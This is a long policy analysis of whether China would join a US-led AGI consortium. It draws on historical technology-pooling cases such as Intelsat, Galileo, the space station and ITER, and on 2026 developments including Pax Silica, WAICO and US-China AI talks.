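One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows why this view is hard to dismiss. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence it is about to build. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. It faces a 10% risk if it goes ahead and a 20% risk if it doesn't, so it goes ahead. To change its mind, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%.

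The two sides disagree mainly about whether a lead can be secure. A lead of a few weeks would give the United States little time for safety work, and China might close it by stealing a model. A lead of two years would be more useful for safety but would also give China more reason to attack. Supporters of a race could answer that American nuclear weapons would deter an attack. That is plausible before superintelligence exists, but China would have to accept the permanent loss of its own deterrent without using force.

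Katzke and Futerman's argument also applies less well to AGI than to superintelligence. They accept that countries might benefit from AGI mainly by using it throughout their economies, in which case the first to develop it would not necessarily gain a decisive advantage. Leading the race and ending it would then both be worth less, so the case for admitting China to an AGI consortium would depend more on what China could contribute.

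Katzke and Futerman want the United States and China to refrain from building superintelligence and to verify each other's compliance, which would be a restraint regime. The two countries could agree to that without sharing any models or research, so even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the race, it doesn't follow that the allies should let China into their laboratory. A restraint regime would, however, require the allies to give up the lead they were hoping for.

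## What rivals did when others pooled space, satellite and fusion technology

China tried to enter three of the largest clubs that pooled capability: Europe's Galileo navigation system, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor. It became a full member and remained one only in ITER. Premise 4, as it stands, implies that rivals would have kept away from such clubs. The Soviet Union did keep away from Intelsat, the satellite communications club, but it would have had only 0.5% of the votes there.

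These cases are too few to prove a general rule, and in most of them the rival had begun its own programme before the members decided whether to let it join. They are still the best evidence available on what governments do when others pool a valuable technology.

### Intelsat and Intersputnik

Intelsat's founders signed their interim agreement in August 1964, when only the United States had launched a communications satellite. According to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010), the agreement took effect for eleven of them, including Britain, Japan, West Germany and the Vatican. The permanent agreement, INTELSAT (1971), invited members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates the use of radio frequencies, to invest in the system and help design, build and own it.

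The United States wanted many countries to join. Grosselin, writing in the *Space Force Journal*, finds that three American presidents put working with other countries, especially newly independent ones, ahead of short-term profit. A telephone network also becomes more useful with each country it reaches, so members had little to lose by admitting another.

The Soviet Union was invited to join Intelsat in 1964 but declined. It would have had 0.5% of the votes against 61% for the United States, according to the CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), a declassified secret memorandum. Votes depended on how much a country invested in the satellites and how much it used them. Moscow objected to these voting rules and to Intelsat's aim of a single global commercial system, which it regarded as hostile to its own Molniya satellites. It also objected that members had to belong to the ITU, which ruled out East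 Germany, North Vietnam, North Korea and China.

In April 1967 the Soviet Union proposed a club of its own, Intersputnik, in which every country would have one vote. It presented the plan to the United Nations in August 1968 with seven co-sponsors, including Czechoslovakia, which it invaded almost immediately afterwards. Nine countries, all communist, signed the final agreement in November 1971. By May 1972 Intelsat had 83 members, seven working satellites and more than 50 ground stations, while the Soviet Union was still testing a prototype for Intersputnik. The equal votes also gave members less power than they seemed to, because only the Soviet Union could build and launch the satellites.

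This is the best case for premise 4. The Americans offered the Soviet Union membership in Intelsat with almost no say, and it refused and formed a bloc. But the Soviet Union had other reasons to want its own system. Molniya's elongated orbits suited a country so far north, and the CIA expected Intersputnik to improve the Warsaw Pact's military communications. The Soviet vote in Intelsat would also have been tiny partly because the country would have used the system so little, so it was refusing something it didn't need very much.

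China's later entry suggests that having an alternative to Intelsat mattered more to rivals than how its votes were allocated. China took its seat in the ITU in 1972 and joined Intelsat in 1977, when votes still depended on investment and use. It had no communications satellite of its own until 1984, whereas the Soviet Union already had them and stayed out. However, China's relations with Washington had also improved a great deal by 1977, which may explain its entry just as well.

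Meanwhile, the Soviet Union obtained some of Intelsat's benefits without joining. When the superpowers upgraded the hotline between their leaders, they agreed to use both satellite systems, and each agreed to build a ground station that worked with the other's system. Soviet officials then asked whether they could use their Intelsat station's spare capacity commercially. Cooperation grew in the 1980s, and observers expected it to lead to membership, but the Soviet Union had not joined by 1989, according to *Soviet space cooperation with Intelsat*.

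### Galileo and BeiDou

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, gives Europe an alternative to GPS, which the American military runs. Anyone can use Galileo's open signal, but the system also has an encrypted service for governments, the Public Regulated Service, which armed forces could use.

The EU and China signed a cooperation agreement on civil satellite navigation in Beijing in October 2003. The text, published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Co-operation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2007), covers research, manufacturing, training and market development. It leaves the encrypted service, security features and critical controls to a separate agreement, should the two sides want one. So even at the start, Europe was offering China a part only in the civil system.

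China accepted and pledged some €200 million, which the European commissioner responsible for Galileo called a "substantial financial stake-holding" (CORDIS, *Council endorses China's participation in Galileo*). Of this, €70 million was for China's part in the development phase and €130 million was for deployment, according to Times Higher Education's *China and Europe*. A Chinese state research centre joined the Galileo Joint Undertaking, the body that managed the system's development, in October 2004. Three Chinese experts joined the Joint Undertaking's Brussels office in April 2005, and Chinese organisations began to receive contracts, which the Chinese centre managed (Times Higher Education).

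By 2007 Europe had shut China out of major decisions. A representative of a Chinese state space company later told a conference in Brussels, "we were invited, and then we were uninvited." Inside GNSS's *Remembrance of Things Past* attributes the exclusion to security concerns and the collapse of the plan to finance Galileo partly with private money. According to *EU-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System*, the United States had disliked the partnership from the beginning on security and economic grounds. The 2003 agreement gave China little protection. It welcomed a Chinese body into the Joint Undertaking but did not promise it a seat in any successor. When the British government printed the text in August 2007, it noted on the cover that the agreement was not in force.

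China's own navigation system, BeiDou, has covered the whole world since 2020. China began building it before Europe excluded it as a partner, so the dates don't support the claim that the exclusion created a competitor. China launched the first BeiDou satellites in 2000, and the 2003 agreement recognises the "advanced state" of the programme. Work on the second generation began in 2004, while China was still a member of the Joint Undertaking. A government whose armed forces need satellite positioning in wartime would have wanted its own system however well Europe had treated it, for much the same reason that Europe did not want to rely on GPS.

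The exclusion may have affected how China behaved towards Galileo. Each side had promised in 2003 to help the other obtain suitable radio frequencies, but by 2009 China had announced that BeiDou would transmit on the frequency that Europe wanted for its encrypted service. Anyone who jammed the Chinese signal in a conflict would probably jam the European one too, and EU officials called the overlap a major security problem. Brian Weeden, a former US Air Force officer, told the Brussels conference that China's move was a calculated response to a slight. It might also have been a practical choice, since good frequencies are scarce. A Commission official conceded at the same event that Chinese participation in EU research had fallen in all areas, though he thought it was recovering.

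Galileo is a mild example of the commitment problem that arises when a rival pays to enter a pool. China pledged money in return for a role that the Europeans later changed. Chinese negotiators would have reason to remember this if a consortium offered to sell them a stake in AGI.

### The space station and Tiangong

The International Space Station is a joint project of the American, Russian, European, Japanese and Canadian space agencies, and its first module reached orbit in 1998. China was never invited to join, although it probably approached the missile regime in 2004 partly in the hope of an invitation. American officials said at the time that Chinese technology was not mature. Zaborsky suspected that their real concern was military, because a crewed spacecraft could also be used for reconnaissance and the partners would have to share information and technology.

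In October 2007 a Chinese vice minister of science, Li Xueyong, said publicly that China hoped to become the International Space Station's seventeenth partner country. The European Space Agency approved the request in 2010, but the United States rejected it in 2011 (Hung 2022, *Did Exclusion Ignite China's Drive to Compete in Space Station Technology?*). China had weakened its case by destroying a satellite in a weapons test earlier in 2007.

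Congress put the exclusion into law in April 2011 with the Wolf Amendment, named after Representative Frank Wolf. It forbids NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral dealings with China or Chinese-owned companies, or on hosting official Chinese visitors. Later versions allow exceptions if NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that an activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology and will not knowingly involve officials who had a direct part in human rights violations.

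The Wolf Amendment is narrower than its reputation suggests. In *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025), Dean Cheng, an analyst who wants to keep the law, points out that it does not cover multilateral meetings or most agencies other than NASA. The US military still warns China about possible collisions in orbit. But a shared space station would be hard to run under such a law, and The Space Review's *Revisiting the Wolf Amendment after 15 years* finds that it has discouraged nearly all cooperation between NASA and China.

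China launched a small test laboratory, Tiangong-1, in September 2011 and the core module of its permanent Tiangong station in April 2021. Several writers describe the station as a result of the amendment. Responsible Statecraft's *Can the US start cooperating with China — in space?* (2021) attributes China's decision to build alone "almost entirely" to American efforts to shut it out. Chang (2024), in *Space Race 2031*, calls Tiangong a natural product of the amendment, and an article published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, makes a similar argument.

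Hung disagrees, although he also thinks the law was a mistake. China's leaders approved a crewed space programme, Project 921, in September 1992. Its three stages were to send astronauts into orbit, test docking and temporary laboratories, and run a permanently crewed station. They did so six years before the first module of the International Space Station was launched and almost nineteen years before Congress passed the law. Tiangong-1 flew only five months after the law passed, so the law can hardly have inspired it. Hung concludes that exclusion had only a minor effect on the pace of Chinese progress.

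This is convincing about where the programme came from, but it doesn't show what China would have done as a partner. China might have spent its money on a module for the shared station and postponed its own station. Dan Hart, a former space executive who argues against Cheng in the Hart and colleagues debate, makes the more modest claim that exclusion strengthened China's resolve, which is consistent with the dates.

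Russia's part in the station suggests what partnership might have done. The project merged American plans for a station called Freedom with Russian plans for Mir-2, bringing in a former adversary that had more experience of space stations than the United States. By Hung's count, Russia supplied six of the seventeen modules. For almost a decade after the space shuttle retired in 2011, only Russian spacecraft carried astronauts to the station. Russia kept all its own capability when it joined, and in 2021 it announced plans to leave and build a separate station. Membership therefore did not end its interest in a national programme, though it may have delayed one for a long time.

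Excluding China also had disadvantages for the United States. Zaborsky reported in 2004 that some experts wanted China in the project because Americans would learn how its military and civilian rocket programmes worked together, and Chinese companies would have something to lose if they sold missiles. The United States got neither benefit. China now leads its own group of partners in planning a research station on the Moon, separately from the American-led Artemis programme. When a damaged spacecraft delayed the return of three Chinese astronauts in November 2025, people online called for an American rescue. The Space Review described this as unlikely, partly because Chinese and American craft use different docking mechanisms.

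Cheng would answer that space cooperation results from good relations and doesn't create them. He describes the joint American-Soviet flight of 1975 as a product of détente. He also doubts that China wants to cooperate and notes that any partner would be working with the Chinese military. If he is right, the terms of a technology project matter less than how good relations between the governments are when they negotiate.

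### ITER

ITER is an experimental reactor under construction in southern France. It is meant to show that nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, can be a practical source of energy. The idea came out of a summit between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1985, so rivals were in the project from the start. China and the United States joined the negotiations in February 2003, according to the European Commission (2006). The United States had not taken part for the first year or so.

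China joined ITER as a full member. Europe pays 45.6% of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States pay 9.1% each. In return, ITER says, every member shares in all the scientific results and intellectual property the project generates. US ITER describes the same bargain in the title of its *~9% for 100% of ITER technology and science*.

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) gives China as much formal power as the United States. Members must agree unanimously to appoint the director-general, set the total budget, change how costs are divided, admit a new member or recommend an amendment. China can therefore block these decisions, as it can in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. On most other questions, members seek consensus and, if they fail, vote with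 weights that reflect their contributions.

The treaty also makes it hard for members to go back on the deal. A member that invents something while working on ITER must give the others an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. No member may withdraw in the first ten years, and one that leaves later still owes its share of the construction cost.

The ITER treaty requires members to use what they get from the project for peaceful purposes, but lets them do as they like with technology they develop independently. They need not transfer anything that their own export-control laws forbid them to share. No member had to close or slow down its national fusion programme to join.

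Members make about nine-tenths of their contributions in kind, by building parts of the reactor at home and shipping them to France. This gives each country's industry practice in making such parts. ITER (2025) credits China with 190,038 units of in-kind contributions by the end of 2024, about 70% more than the United States' 110,427, although the two countries have equal cost shares.

Caixin's *Experimental International Reactor Powers China's Dreams of Limitless Energy* (2020) cites Huo Yuping, a physicist who campaigned for China to join ITER. He said the country joined partly for the project's value to future power plants and partly to train people who could build a Chinese reactor. Membership cost about 5 billion yuan. Some Chinese academicians thought their country was too far behind to benefit, and asked in a letter to the leadership what elementary school students could learn by going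 to college. Huo replied that ITER was a global fusion club whose entry fee would only rise. He also pressed the government to spend as much on fusion at home as it gave to ITER.

China pursued its own fusion programme alongside ITER. Days after the members chose the French site in 2005, state media announced that China would build its own reactor, Lanfranco reported in *China To Build Its Own Fusion Reactor* (2005). A smaller experimental machine, EAST, has run in Hefei since 2006. China is now assembling a larger one there, BEST, and aims to produce its first electricity in 2030, according to Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use* (2026). ITER does not expect to begin research until 2034.

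In July 2026 Chinese engineers completed tests on a fusion magnet that stores three times as much energy as its counterparts in ITER. The director of the institute that built it emphasised that China could now make everything from the raw materials to the finished coils (Li and Tao (2026), in *China completes world's largest fusion magnet, clearing key hurdle for 'artificial sun'*). China remains in ITER, however, and in November 2025 it launched its own international fusion programme (Zhu (2025), in *China launches intl program for fusion energy research*), which will give foreign scientists access to BEST and other Chinese machines, according to Sixth Tone. In April 2026 ENN, a private Chinese company, joined physics research linked to ITER on the same footing as public institutes in the member countries (ITER (2026)).

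It is hard to say how much of this progress is due to ITER. The head of China's ITER office told state media that Chinese voices were barely audible at fusion conferences before the country joined, but he had an interest in saying so. The domestic spending that Huo demanded may have mattered more. Membership did not hold the Chinese programme back, and it probably helped.

The existing members had good reasons to accept this. They were struggling to pay for the reactor, and China brought money and parts. They also had no lead to lose, because no country had a working fusion power plant and ITER was going to publish its results anyway.

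### CERN and Dubna

Twelve European countries founded the physics laboratory CERN in 1954, without the Soviet Union. Its convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available, so outsiders can read them. Two years later the Soviet Union and its allies founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow. The institute was partly an answer to CERN, but it grew out of existing Soviet laboratories, one of which had been running an accelerator since 1949. The two organisations were soon exchanging scientists.

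China, then a Soviet ally, was a founding member of the institute at Dubna and paid about a fifth of its budget. Wang Ganchang, a Chinese physicist who led a team there that discovered a new particle, went home in 1960 and became one of the leaders of China's nuclear weapons programme. By the mid-1960s the alliance had collapsed and China had left the institute. The Soviet Union could keep the accelerator, but Chinese physicists took their training home. An AGI consortium that employed researchers from many countries would face the same risk if a member's government, even one that is now an ally, later fell out with the others.

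### The cases compared

| Project and rival | Military value | Rival's voice | Rival's access to the core technology | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, Soviet Union | Moderate | 0.5% of the votes on offer | Part-ownership on offer | Refused, then led Intersputnik |
| Intelsat, China | Moderate | Votes weighted by investment and use | Part-ownership | Joined in 1977 |
| Galileo, China | High | A role in the development body until about 2007 | Civil work only | Lost its role, completed BeiDou |
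| Space station, China | Moderate | None | None | Built Tiangong, leads a lunar project |
| Space station, Russia | Moderate | Full partner | Full partner, with its own modules and spacecraft | Joined, later planned its own station |
| ITER, China | Low | Equal to the United States, with a veto on major decisions | All results, for research | Stayed in, builds its own reactors |
| CERN, Soviet Union | Low | None | Published results | Led Dubna, exchanged scientists |
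| Dubna, China | Some | Full member | Full | Left after its split with Moscow |

Premise 4 does badly as a general claim about rivals. China sought to join three capability pools, Galileo, the space station and ITER, and pledged large sums to two of them. The members' reluctance kept it out of the space station and pushed it out of Galileo's governance. This is what one would expect for a pool with equal rights. The Soviet Union's refusal to join Intelsat looks more like a rejection of subordinate membership.

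Military value seems to explain much of how willing members were to share. China got full access in ITER but only to the civil part of Galileo. Relations between the powers also matter, though their effect is hard to separate from that of the terms. China joined the ITER talks, signed the Galileo agreement and entered the Nuclear Suppliers Group between February 2003 and May 2004, when its relations with Europe and the United States were unusually good, and the same applications might have failed ten years later.

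Exclusion has no clear effect on whether a rival builds its own system. China has built or is building its own version of all three technologies, including fusion, where it had full access through ITER. It also decided to develop BeiDou and a space station before the exclusions that people blame for those decisions. So Tiangong isn't good evidence that keeping China out backfired, and ITER gives no reason to think that letting China in would have stopped it from building its own system.

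Admission may have changed how China's national programmes fit with the shared ones. In fusion, China supplies parts to ITER and invites foreign scientists to its own machines. In navigation, the two sides ended up in a dispute over frequencies, and in human spaceflight their spacecraft can't dock with each other. But fusion is also by far the least sensitive of the three, so this difference could have more to do with the technology than with membership.

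None of these projects required a rival to shut down a successful programme. Intelsat came closest, with its aim of a single global system, and the Soviet Union gave that aim as one of its reasons for staying out. A monopoly on frontier training would require rivals to give up far more. The cases where a rival joined a pool are therefore weak evidence that China would accept such a monopoly, because each of those rivals could carry on with its own work.

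### Which cases an AGI project resembles

Like Intelsat, Forethought's consortium would have an American majority and aim for a single system. It could give China nearly a quarter of the votes, far more than the half of one per cent that the Soviet Union refused. But the Soviet Union lost little by refusing, because it could still make international calls and Intelsat's satellites did not threaten its security. A country outside a successful AGI consortium could lose much more, which would make membership more attractive but also make it more dangerous to rely on a club that others controlled.

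Like an AGI project, Galileo has military value and more than one level of access. The Europeans could let China work on the open signal while keeping the encrypted one to themselves, and a consortium could similarly let China use a model remotely without giving it the weights. The separation would be harder with AI because a single general-purpose model might help with both medicine and weapons design, so the consortium would have to decide which requests to allow.

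The space station resembles an AGI project in two ways. The European agency was willing to have China as a partner, but American opposition was enough to prevent it, as it probably would be in a consortium with an American majority. The Chinese programme was also well under way when Congress acted, just as Chinese AI companies are already close to the frontier. The stakes were lower, however, because a space station brings prestige and scientific results but doesn't help its owners build the next one several times faster.

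ITER is the only one of the recent projects that gave China full rights and kept it as a member, and it is the least like an AGI project. Fusion was decades from commercial use when China joined, and the other members needed China's money. Frontier AI models already have commercial and military uses, and American companies have raised enormous sums to build them without Chinese help. ITER has also been very slow, which matters less when nobody is close to a working product. An AI consortium that slow would soon fall behind the national projects it was meant to replace.

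ITER's terms might still be useful for AI work that is further from military use, such as research on testing models or keeping them under control. The members could share the results equally, and China could take part without closing its laboratories.

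## How China has answered allied AI groupings

China has so far responded to American-led cooperation on AI by founding its own international organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and by negotiating directly with Washington. Neither China nor the allies have built an AGI consortium. The allies' main AI grouping, Pax Silica, deals with supply chains, while WAICO deals with governance and development. Neither grouping trains frontier models or gives its members a share in any, so both are imperfect evidence of how China would respond to a club that did.

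### Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 with representatives of Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The members want secure supplies of everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, shows 25 signatories by August 2026. One is the European Union, which joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Thirty-five countries have signed a separate, looser text, the AI Opportunity Statement.

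Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* that Pax Silica gives members access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects and encourages joint projects and coordinated export controls. None of this is binding. Coordinated export controls would make Pax Silica something like a supplier regime. Joint investment would pool some money, as in a capability-pooling club, but members have not promised one another chips or models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some observers already call it a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

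The group excludes China by design, since Chinese membership would conflict with its aim of relying less on China. The United States wants to reduce that dependence especially for rare earths, according to a summary of Financial Times reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). China had used its near-monopolies in such minerals to retaliate during the tariff war with the United States.

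In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The department planned to warn them that they could not stay in the American coalition if they also joined China's framework, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026). The draft, which does not name China, includes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether officials would change the wording first.

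Kazakhstan seems to have prompted the letter. It joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, and was then the only country known to have joined both. It also has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips, so Washington had reason both to worry about its loyalties and to avoid driving it away.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department's announcement, quoted in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), names the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign later that week, so other counts may be higher.

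The signatories agreed on a common framework for identifying what they need to protect. It covers infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems, and "sensitive technologies", which include goods, software, materials and knowledge. A technology can count as sensitive if it might give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of their national rules and proposed five working groups, including one on AI security.

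They have not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or on binding limits on exports to China, as 凤凰网 points out. The founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had gone further by 1978, when they published their guidelines. But a shared definition of sensitive technology is a good starting point for a control list, so the declaration could be an early step towards a supplier regime for AI. If so, China would be one of its main targets, as it was for the missile regime.

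European governments have been less enthusiastic than Washington. Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported opposition to the American plans and fears among some EU members that rules this broad would restrict their own technology policy and regulation. In September, the European Commission had also joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI and perhaps an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a body might include China, unlike Pax Silica.

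### China's objection to exclusive groups

The day after the signing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI was the common property of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive small circles, according to 第一财经's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). When a reporter asked whether the declaration would affect the coming meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, Mao said only that the two sides were in contact about it.

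This complaint was about exclusion, but China didn't ask to join. Chinese criticism of a club is a poor guide to whether China would join it on acceptable terms. China had long attacked the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a cartel before applying for membership, and it kept criticising the missile regime after failing to get in.

The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily came closer to suggesting what terms China would reject. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, its editorial of 24 November, said that China would neither close its doors in response to restrictions nor surrender control of critical technologies to others. Keeping that control would rule out a monopoly consortium in which China gave up frontier training for a minority share. An editorial does not bind the government, but this one is consistent with China's decisions to build its own satellite navigation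 system and space stations.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The intergovernmental organisation has its headquarters in the city. People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its stated purpose as promoting international cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". According to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), the founders include China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan are among the Asian members.

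The benefits to members are less clear. Chinese state media described the organisation's principles, such as joint contribution and shared benefit, but did not mention any chips, models or money for members. For now the main benefits seem to be a founder's status and a voice in discussions of AI governance, the same benefits that drew China into the supplier regimes, according to premises 1 and 2. Most of the founders have no frontier AI companies, so they have very little to give up and can reasonably join for status and voice alone. China would have its own frontier programme to protect if it considered an AGI consortium.

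China may attract more countries through its open models, which anyone can download, than through WAICO. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of US-China talks, describes an order under American export-control law that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, an Anthropic model. It suggests the order may have pushed companies and governments elsewhere to consider Chinese open models, since Washington could not cut off access to them in the same way. If an American consortium offered its partners remote access, even allies would suspect that Washington might cut it off.

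WAICO does not look much like a bloc whose members stick together against another group. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and Kazakhstan also belongs to Pax Silica. In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a plan to use AI in science and give researchers more access to advanced computing. They apparently included Kazakhstan and Indonesia, both founders of WAICO, judging by IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). According to a September report by CSIS, a Washington think tank, cited in Science and Technology Daily, many middle powers are joining everything instead of choosing sides. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the memberships do overlap.

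Still, the overlap is small. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela are unlikely to join Pax Silica, and most of the American coalition's best-known members are close US allies. The two memberships already follow political lines fairly closely, even though no rule prevents a country from belonging to both.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

While these groups were forming, the American and Chinese governments were also talking to each other. In an earlier attempt, officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for the first intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society blames this mainly on the channel's dependence on diplomats and White House staff, without the support of an institution that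 had both technical expertise and authority over frontier models.

Trump and Xi took up AI again at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal summit outcome, but Washington had issued no matching statement when Asia Society wrote its analysis. In September the two presidents met for three days in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

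The two presidents met again for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes warm gestures on both sides and unresolved disagreements over AI chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent mentioned other safeguards but did not explain how either government would check on the other.

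China went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting even though the San Francisco Declaration had been issued four days earlier and the US Commerce Department had moved on 16 November to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Exclusion from allied groups evidently doesn't stop China from discussing limits on AI with the country that is excluding it.

These agreements are a modest form of restraint. The military one places the same limit on both sides, and neither has to share a model or close a laboratory. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect it, and in the same interview he argued that American labs had to keep their lead. China is also an equal party to a bilateral agreement, which it would not be in an American-led consortium. But both governments may have wanted the military limit anyway, since few leaders would want to hand a major military decision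 to a machine.

Stricter agreements would need officials who can test frontier models and have the authority to act on the results. Asia Society finds that neither the US nor the Chinese government has combined this expertise and authority. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience testing these models outside the AI companies, but it works through voluntary arrangements and cannot stop a release. In China, several ministries and technical bodies work on the subject, and none is clearly in charge of assessing frontier risks. Asia Society expects that it will take at least a year or two to produce a set of technical and political channels, rather than a single treaty.

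It suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse could be the easiest subject to discuss first, because neither Washington nor Beijing wants other states or groups to get such weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union shared a similar interest when they helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Cyberattacks are also an obvious shared risk, but they are harder to discuss because Washington accuses China of attacking American infrastructure and stealing American technology.

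### How far China trails

The terms China would accept in any of these talks depend on how well it could do without an agreement. Anthropic estimates that Chinese models are at least several months behind the leading American ones. The gap in chips is much larger. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and the technology around them.

The two estimates are compatible. Chinese companies can train good models with chips they did not make, including chips they rent in data centres abroad. They can also train on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. The restrictions of 16 November were partly meant to stop the renting. If they work, the gap between the two countries' models could grow, particularly if progress continues to require more and more computing power. But Science and Technology Daily cites an AP report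 from June that American controls had sped up the growth of Chinese chipmakers and weakened Nvidia's position in the Chinese market.

Bessent also reported that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. If China will forgo good American chips now to depend less on Washington, it may value the chips in Forethought's offer less than its shortage of computing power would suggest. But the H200 is a second-tier chip, and China might be more tempted by the best ones.

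A lag of months gives China a strong outside option, because it can expect to reach today's frontier by itself fairly soon. The same lag would worry China more if AI began to speed up AI research, because the leader could then make a great deal of progress in those months.

### Exclusion or ambition

The order of events does not support seeing WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, even though China founded it seven months after the American coalition began.

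| Date | The United States and its partners | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States begins restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China | |
| 2023 | | Xi proposes a Global AI Governance Initiative |
| July 2025 | | China proposes WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai |
| December 2025 | Seven countries launch Pax Silica | |
| June 2026 | Kazakhstan and the EU join Pax Silica | |
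| July 2026 | | China and 28 other countries sign the WAICO agreement |
| August 2026 | Reuters reports the draft letter telling partners to choose | |
| November 2026 | Ten countries sign the San Francisco Declaration | The foreign ministry objects to exclusive groups |

China proposed WAICO five months before Pax Silica existed. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Xi presented it as a response to the Global South, the developing countries that want more say over AI. Leaders prefer to describe their plans as generous rather than defensive, so these speeches prove little about motive. The dates are better evidence, and they suggest that China would have founded something like WAICO even if Washington had never launched Pax Silica.

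Exclusion could still have played a part. The American chip restrictions came before the 2023 initiative, so China already had reason to fear being kept out of the most important parts of the AI industry. But WAICO would be an odd answer to a shortage of chips, since nothing China has announced suggests that the organisation will supply any. China's domestic chip programme is the obvious response. WAICO, which is based in Shanghai, makes more sense as a way to win influence over the rules and goodwill among countries that the leading AI powers have mostly ignored.

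Pax Silica may also have helped China recruit members for WAICO, since some countries may have decided to join after seeing the United States form a group without them. No country formally announced that it would join in the year after China proposed WAICO, and then 29 signed on one day. That timing may have had nothing to do with Pax Silica, though, because treaties often take a year to negotiate and governments commonly wait for the signing ceremony to announce their decision.

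The leadership reading therefore fits the founding of WAICO better, but American policy may do more to decide what it becomes. An organisation whose members also work with the United States is unlikely to act as a bloc. If Washington sent the August letter and enforced it, countries like Kazakhstan would have to choose between China and the United States, and those that chose China would depend on it more. China might then lead something much closer to a bloc, without having required anyone to choose.

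No allied AI club has offered China membership, so none of this counts as a refusal to join one. An AGI consortium might make the offer if its members needed China to stop racing.

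## Terms that could make membership worth having and worth granting

China could enter an allied consortium only if both China and the members gained from it and each trusted the other to keep its promises later. No published proposal achieves all of this, but several contain terms that would help, and some of these terms work better together.

### Shared limits and separate programmes

The United States and China could start by accepting the same limits on AI development and leave membership for later. Each would keep its own companies, chips and models.

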